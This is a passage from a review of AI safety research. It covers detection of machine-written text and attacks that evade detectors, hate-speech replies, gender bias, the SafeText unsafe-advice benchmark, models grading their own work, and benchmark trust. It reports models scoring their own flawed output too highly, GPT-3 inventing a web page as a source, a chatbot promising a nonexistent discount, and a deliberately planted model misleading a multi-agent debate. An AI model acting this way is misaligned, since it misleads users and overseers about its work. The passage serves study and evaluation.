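- **A detector of machine-written text** did very well when its training examples came from the same source as the test passages. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more suspicious than a random human one, so 50 percent is guessing. The detector scored between 91.4 and 99.7 percent on familiar material, but only 50.7 to 64.8 after training on other GPT-3 text of similar style, topic and length.

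Even a perfect detector of this type would be an imperfect defense against falsehood, because people write false things and models write true ones.

### Detecting machine-written text without training

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DNA-GPT*, tried to avoid the problem of unfamiliar material by not training a detector at all. The method uses the suspected model itself:

1. Cut the text in the middle.
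2. Give the first half to the model and have it write several new endings.
3. Compare each new ending with the real one by counting the n-grams, or runs of *n* words, that they share.
4. If the overlap is above a chosen threshold, classify the text as machine-written.

Suppose the real ending is "the river rose quickly after the storm" and the model writes "the river rose quickly during the night". The real ending contains five runs of three words, and the model's ending repeats two of them. A model continuing its own text tends to repeat the same phrases, while a human author is more likely to have used different ones. If the model's probabilities are available, the method can compare those instead of counting shared runs.

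On four English datasets and one German one, DNA-GPT outperformed OpenAI's own classifier, which was trained on millions of texts. The tests included text from GPT-4 and from open-weight models. Yang and colleagues also report that the method still worked after someone revised the machine's text, and that it could help identify which model had written a passage. However, *AuthentiGPT* (2023), which presents a rival method, points out that DNA-GPT still needs some training data, because choosing its threshold takes labeled examples.

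Other researchers have had less success with DNA-GPT. *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (2024) compares detectors on text from 12 models. DNA-GPT averaged 57.4 out of 100 on news articles, 71.6 on Reddit posts and 74.9 on stories. A much simpler method, which only measures how probable the text is under a model, did slightly better on the news articles, at 59.7. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), DNA-GPT's results were "quite poor" except on text generated with little randomness in the choice of words. That makes sense, since a model that draws its words more randomly is less likely to repeat itself. But the researchers thought their setup differed too much from the one DNA-GPT was meant for, so these results don't clearly refute the method.

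How well detectors work now depends heavily on how much text they have. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025), all nine detectors tested were nearly perfect on unaltered text once they had a handful of documents by the same author. Paraphrasing and other known attacks weakened some detectors but usually left at least one working well, while the paper's new attack defeated all nine when they had only a few documents. A website that can examine an account's whole history is therefore much better placed to detect machine-written text than a teacher with one essay.

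Single texts may also be getting harder to classify. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DNA-DetectLLM*, an unrelated method despite the name, describe a significant overlap between the measurable features of human and machine writing. High scores can also be misleading, because a detector can succeed by sorting texts by length if the machine texts in a test are longer than the human ones. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) guards against this by trimming both sets of texts to matching lengths.

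### Recognizing hate speech and replying to it

Hateful posts are easier to recognize, at least when they contain slurs. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) asked whether software could also write replies that discourage hate speech, because banned users often move to another site, as many did from Twitter to Gab.

They collected 5,020 conversations from ten Reddit forums with a reputation for toxicity and 11,825 from Gab. To find them, they searched for hateful keywords that Mai ElSherief and others had compiled, then retrieved the comments before and after each match. Three paid workers read each conversation, marked the hateful posts and wrote a reply of up to 140 characters that might deter the speaker. A post counted as hateful if at least two of the three agreed. The workers wrote more than 41,000 usable replies.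 Many named the offensive word and asked the user to stop, and some began with sympathy ("I understand your frustration, but ...").

The best programs for spotting hateful posts scored 89.6 out of 100 on Gab and 77.5 on Reddit, using F1, a measure that accounts for both missed posts and false alarms. Because the conversations came from a keyword search, these scores don't show how well the programs would find hatred expressed in polite language.

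Writing replies to hate speech proved harder. Qian and colleagues trained three models and asked workers which model's reply would best reduce hate speech. On Gab, workers chose the model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded replies that fit the conversation, in 41.6 percent of comparisons, about twice as often as either of the others. On Reddit it did no better than a simpler model. When human replies were among the choices, workers preferred them at least 70 percent of the time. Some generated replies were irrelevant, such as one that answered a racist slur with a lecture about disability.

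Much of this did not show in the automatic scores, which measure how closely a generated reply matches the wording of the human ones. The three models scored about equally. Qian and colleagues found that giving the same reply, "Please do not use derogatory language", to every Gab conversation scored 18.2 on one such measure, compared with only 23.9 for the best model. Stock phrases score well because so many of the workers used them.

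The workers' preferences are better evidence, but they are still guesses about what would change someone else's behavior. The researchers didn't test the replies on the people who had written the hateful posts. A reply that seems firm and reasonable to a paid reader might persuade its target, provoke an argument or have no effect. Finding out would require sending such replies to some users and not others, then comparing what they post over the following weeks.

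## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking the model?

A model can cause harm in ordinary use, even if nobody has stripped out its safety training. It may treat men and women differently, approve of dangerous household advice, or rate its own mistakes highly. William Wang and his colleagues have measured all three problems. They mostly tested models from 2019 to 2024, which developers have since replaced several times, so the error rates below are a poor guide to current models.

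### Gender and language

In 2019 the group reviewed what researchers knew about gender bias in language software. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, start from a distinction by the scholar Kate Crawford. Allocation bias means that a system distributes resources unfairly, as a résumé filter would if it preferred men. Representation bias concerns how a system portrays or recognizes a group, and the review divides it into four kinds:

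- Denigration is the use of derogatory terms for a group.
- Stereotyping reinforces an existing stereotype. When one system translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian and back, the nurse became a woman and the doctor a man.
- Recognition bias means that a system is less accurate for one group, as when speech recognition works better on male voices.
- Under-representation means that a group appears too rarely.

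One mistake can belong to several kinds. If a captioning program labels a woman as a man because she is sitting at a computer, it has both misidentified her gender and repeated a stereotype.

A simple way to look for bias is to swap the gendered words in a sentence and see whether the program does equally well on both versions. But averaging the results across occupations can hide bias. Suppose a program correctly links "secretary" to a woman 60 percent of the time and to a man 20 percent of the time, with the figures reversed for "doctor". Its average is 40 percent for both genders, yet it is biased. Better tests score each occupation separately.

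The review compares seven ways to reduce bias. Some require retraining the model, which is expensive, while others adjust a finished model.

| Method | What it does | Retraining | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapping | Adds a copy of the training text with genders reversed | Yes | Doubles the text and creates nonsense such as "he gave birth" |
| Gender tagging | Labels each sentence with the speaker's gender, which helps when translating "I'm happy" into French | Yes | Someone must know the speaker's gender |
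| Bias fine-tuning | Trains first on less biased data from a related task | Yes | Did worse than swapping in one comparison |
| Gender-neutral embeddings | Confines gender to a few of the numbers that represent a word | Yes | Unproven for languages with grammatical gender |
| Adversarial learning | Trains a model so that a second model can't detect gender | Yes | Tested on few tasks |
| Hard debiasing | Removes gender from the numbers that represent neutral words | No | Stereotyped words stay close together |
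| Constrained predictions | Limits the ratio of men to women in the output | No | Tested on few tasks |

Hard debiasing is the most mathematical of these. Many programs represent a word as a vector, a list of numbers, and give related words similar vectors. Researchers find a direction *g*, of length one, that separates pairs such as "he" and "she". They then change the vector *w* of a neutral word such as "instructor":

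*w*_new = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

The term in brackets measures how far the word leans toward one gender, and subtracting it leaves no lean in that direction. But the review cites a 2019 finding by Gonen and Goldberg that words with similar stereotypes still cluster together afterward, so a program could probably pick up the stereotype from a word's neighbors.

Sun and colleagues found no agreed way to measure gender bias. Most methods for reducing it fixed one component of a system, and nobody knew how the fixes would work together. Researchers had also worked mostly on English and assumed two genders. Developers who compile word lists by hand may build in their own biases. There was still no agreed measure two years later, when *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) covered 304 papers and criticized their inconsistent measures and narrow definitions.

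An experiment by Wang's group showed that gender-swapping, a popular remedy for gender bias, can backfire. In *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction*, Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested software that turns sentences into database entries, such as who is married to whom, on more than 45,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The software scored about four points higher out of 100 at identifying spouses in articles about men than in articles about women. Training on equal numbers of men and women nearly closed that gap and lowered overall performance by less than three points. Gender-swapping also lowered performance, but it widened the average gap across all the facts tested.

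In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) trained a model to rewrite sentences in gender-neutral English. "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" becomes "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up", so the model has to change "grows" but not "is". It got fewer than 1 percent of words wrong on 500 test sentences. It made more mistakes on feminine sentences, partly because about 70 percent of the gendered Wikipedia sentences it learned from were masculine.

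Image generators serve some languages much better than others. In *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, Saxon and Wang (2023) prompted nine models for pictures of 193 simple things in seven languages. They measured how closely each model's pictures matched those it produced from prompts in its main training language, usually English. The average score was 67 out of 100 for English prompts and 31 for Hebrew. One model drew desert or Mediterranean scenery when asked in Hebrew for an eye. In *Lost in Translation?*, Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024) found translation errors in the test's Spanish, Japanese and Chinese word lists, so mistranslated prompts caused some of the apparent failures in those languages.

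### Dangerous everyday advice

Bad advice can injure someone without containing any violent words. *SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of spraying the lubricant WD-40 on squeaking brake discs. A reader who doesn't know that brakes work by friction won't see the danger.

The researchers collected such advice from two joke forums on Reddit. Paid workers picked out posts that could cause physical harm, then kept those that a child might lack the common sense to ignore. Other workers wrote safe advice for the same situations. The benchmark has 367 situations and 1,465 pieces of advice, 370 of them unsafe.

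OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly classified 88.8 percent of the safe advice and 75.9 percent of the unsafe advice. It labeled the brake tip safe. Its overall accuracy was 85.5 percent, but labeling everything safe would have scored about 75 percent, so the result for unsafe advice is more informative.

Levy and colleagues also had models complete the situations themselves. Only 0.5 percent of GPT-3's completions were unsafe, compared with 1.5 percent for the older GPT-2 and 7 percent for a version of GPT-2 with extra training on commonsense facts. The extra training made the model write more instructions, while the other two often wrote harmless remarks that gave no advice, so the higher rate doesn't show that common sense makes a model dangerous.

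Mei, Levy and Wang (2022), in *Foveate, Attribute, and Rationalize*, tried to improve the safety judgments by looking things up. Their system, FARM, has three steps. Asked whether to store leftover lemonade in a copper vessel, it would:

1. Name the missing knowledge: "interaction between lemonade and a copper vessel".
2. Search for that phrase, in one version keeping only results from .org, .edu and .gov sites.
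3. Decide whether the advice is safe and give a reason that names the source.

Accuracy on SafeText rose from 85.5 to 91.4 percent, and accuracy on unsafe advice rose from 75.9 to as much as 95.9 percent. However, FARM used a newer version of GPT-3 than the original test and gave it up to 16 worked examples, while the original test gave none. Some of the gain probably came from those changes, and the published scores don't separate their effect from that of the search. The search also gives users sources they can check. Without it, GPT-3 sometimes invented a web page to support its answer.

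A model may also get a question right only in one wording. Mei, Levy and Wang (2023), in *ASSERT*, generated new versions of the SafeText questions automatically. Take "If someone burns popcorn in the microwave, should you open the windows?" One method would reword it, perhaps as "Would it be a good idea to open the windows?" Another would change the situation, for example to burnt toast. (The reworded question and the toast are invented here. For changed situations, the study used only unsafe advice.)

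Rewording the examples lowered the accuracy of Alpaca, a small open-weight model, by 7.3 points on safe advice and by 10.6 points on safe advice about the outdoors. GPT-4's accuracy changed by less than a point. Changing the situation in the examples moved scores by up to 11 points. Most of these scores rose, because the researchers had discarded new examples that people didn't clearly recognize as dangerous, which left easier ones.

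GPT-4's error rate rose by 17 percentage points, to about 20 percent, when a question about something dangerous came with a supposed benefit. GPT-3.5's error rate on such questions was about 14 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because each model was given benefits it had written itself, and GPT-4 may have written more convincing ones. Mei and colleagues point out that a user could innocently create the same conditions by asking about the advantages of a risky idea and then asking whether to try it.

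SafeText puts small wounds and deaths in the same category of harm, and all its workers lived in four English-speaking countries. The two later studies have the same limits because they use SafeText.

### Models that mark their own work

In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticizes it, writes a new version and repeats. It keeps a revision only if it gives the new version a higher score. This can work only if the scores are accurate.

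Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested six models on translation, mathematics and writing text that had to include a list of given concepts. They defined self-bias as the average gap between the score a model gives its own output and the score that the output deserves:

Bias = (1/*n*) × Σ (own score − true score)

*n* is the number of outputs. A positive result means the model scores its own outputs too high. For translation, a perfect text scores 0, and each minor error subtracts one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers mostly used an automatic measure as the true score, but a graduate student also graded a sample of 50 translations from Yoruba into English. The table shows the bias measured against the student's grades.

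| Model | First version | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. In one case, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 wrote about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human grader scored it −11. Two revisions later, the sentence still described four rats and still had the diabetes backward. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

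Xu and colleagues also measured whether the errors were lopsided, since large overestimates and underestimates could cancel out in an average. Their second statistic, distance skewness, is 0 when the errors are symmetrical and approaches 1 when they all lie on one side. For GPT-4, it rose from 0.45 to 0.69. But an automatic scorer rated the revised texts as more fluent and easier to understand, so self-refinement seems to have improved the style of the sentences without correcting them.

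Some of this growth in bias would happen with any unreliable judge. A system that keeps only the higher-scoring versions will tend to keep those whose scores are too high by chance. The same effect probably explains part of why Llama 2's bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 when it chose its best translation from 32 attempts instead of scoring a single one. This matters for training because some developers have models rank their own answers and then train them on the top-ranked ones.

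A further test gives better evidence that models favor their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini at first underrated translations from another system. After the two models reworded those translations, the true quality was lower, but the models scored them more generously relative to that quality.

The paper proposes two remedies:

- **Larger models.** The bias of the largest Llama 2 leveled off after the fifth round, while that of two smaller versions kept growing.
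- **Outside feedback.** A separate program marked the place, type and severity of each error but didn't supply the correction. Bias fell and the translations improved. With this help GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice almost completely.

The program giving the feedback could see a correct human translation, which a real user wouldn't have. The result shows that these models could fix mistakes once something reliable had found them. Finding the mistakes was harder, as it was for Logic-LM when a translation was valid but wrong.

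Judging answers also involves recognizing questions that have no definite answer. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) collected 6,884 questions, about half without a definite answer, such as "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" GPT-4 scored 0.762 out of 1 at telling the two kinds apart. Fine-tuning raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 0.545 to 0.788, though the fine-tuned models answered slightly fewer ordinary questions correctly. The scores were based on whether responses contained phrases that express uncertainty, so they didn't measure whether a model's explanation was sound.

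If a model can't judge its own answers reliably, several models might check one another. In a debate, they compare answers over several rounds and try to agree. But *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) found that one persuasive participant arguing for a wrong answer can mislead the group. The researchers planted that participant deliberately. A confidently mistaken model might do the same damage by accident, but the experiment didn't test this. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) later set out a test in which a judge model must choose between a plain true answer and a forceful false one.

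### How far can the scores be trusted?

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), which Wang co-authored, argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave in a particular job. One reason is saturation, meaning that models eventually score near the maximum on any popular fixed test, partly because its questions end up in later training data. Another is that a score may not reflect the ability it is meant to measure, just as an answer key would get 100 percent on an exam without understanding the subject.

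Their main example is a customer service chatbot that promised an Air Canada passenger a bereavement discount that didn't exist. A Canadian court made the airline pay. Saxon and colleagues presume, without establishing it, that the chatbot used a GPT model. They note that GPT-3.5 was then close to the best on a wide range of general tests, but those tests could hardly have predicted this mistake.

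They want tests built around a specific job. An airline would list its rules, a second model would play difficult customers, such as a stranded traveler or a child playing a prank, and a program would check each reply against the rules. Because the conversations are new each time, a model can't memorize them. This works better for discounts than for safety advice, because nobody can write down every safety rule in advance. A company that has to choose a model before it knows exactly how it will use it also needs a general comparison. *ASSERT* goes partway toward the proposal for job-specific tests, since it generates new questions, but it draws them all from one fixed collection.

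How much memorization distorts a score seems to depend on the task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) examined the Pythia models, whose training text is public. The researchers counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer appeared together in that text, then checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to the more frequent combinations. As the models grew, this correlation strengthened only for factual questions. In translation and mathematical reasoning, larger models produced more novel output. The result for factual questions fits the earlier finding that the largest GPT-2 repeated more conspiracy theories than the smallest. But such a correlation can't show whether a model memorized any particular answer. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes the balance between memorization and generalization as an open question.

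Language models may have trained on SafeText's test material or text like it. The benchmark's unsafe advice came from public Reddit posts, and Levy and colleagues thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had probably trained on similar text. The benchmark itself has been public since 2022, with every item labeled safe or unsafe. If a current model got nearly everything right, a tester would need new questions to find out whether it could recognize danger or had trained on the answers.
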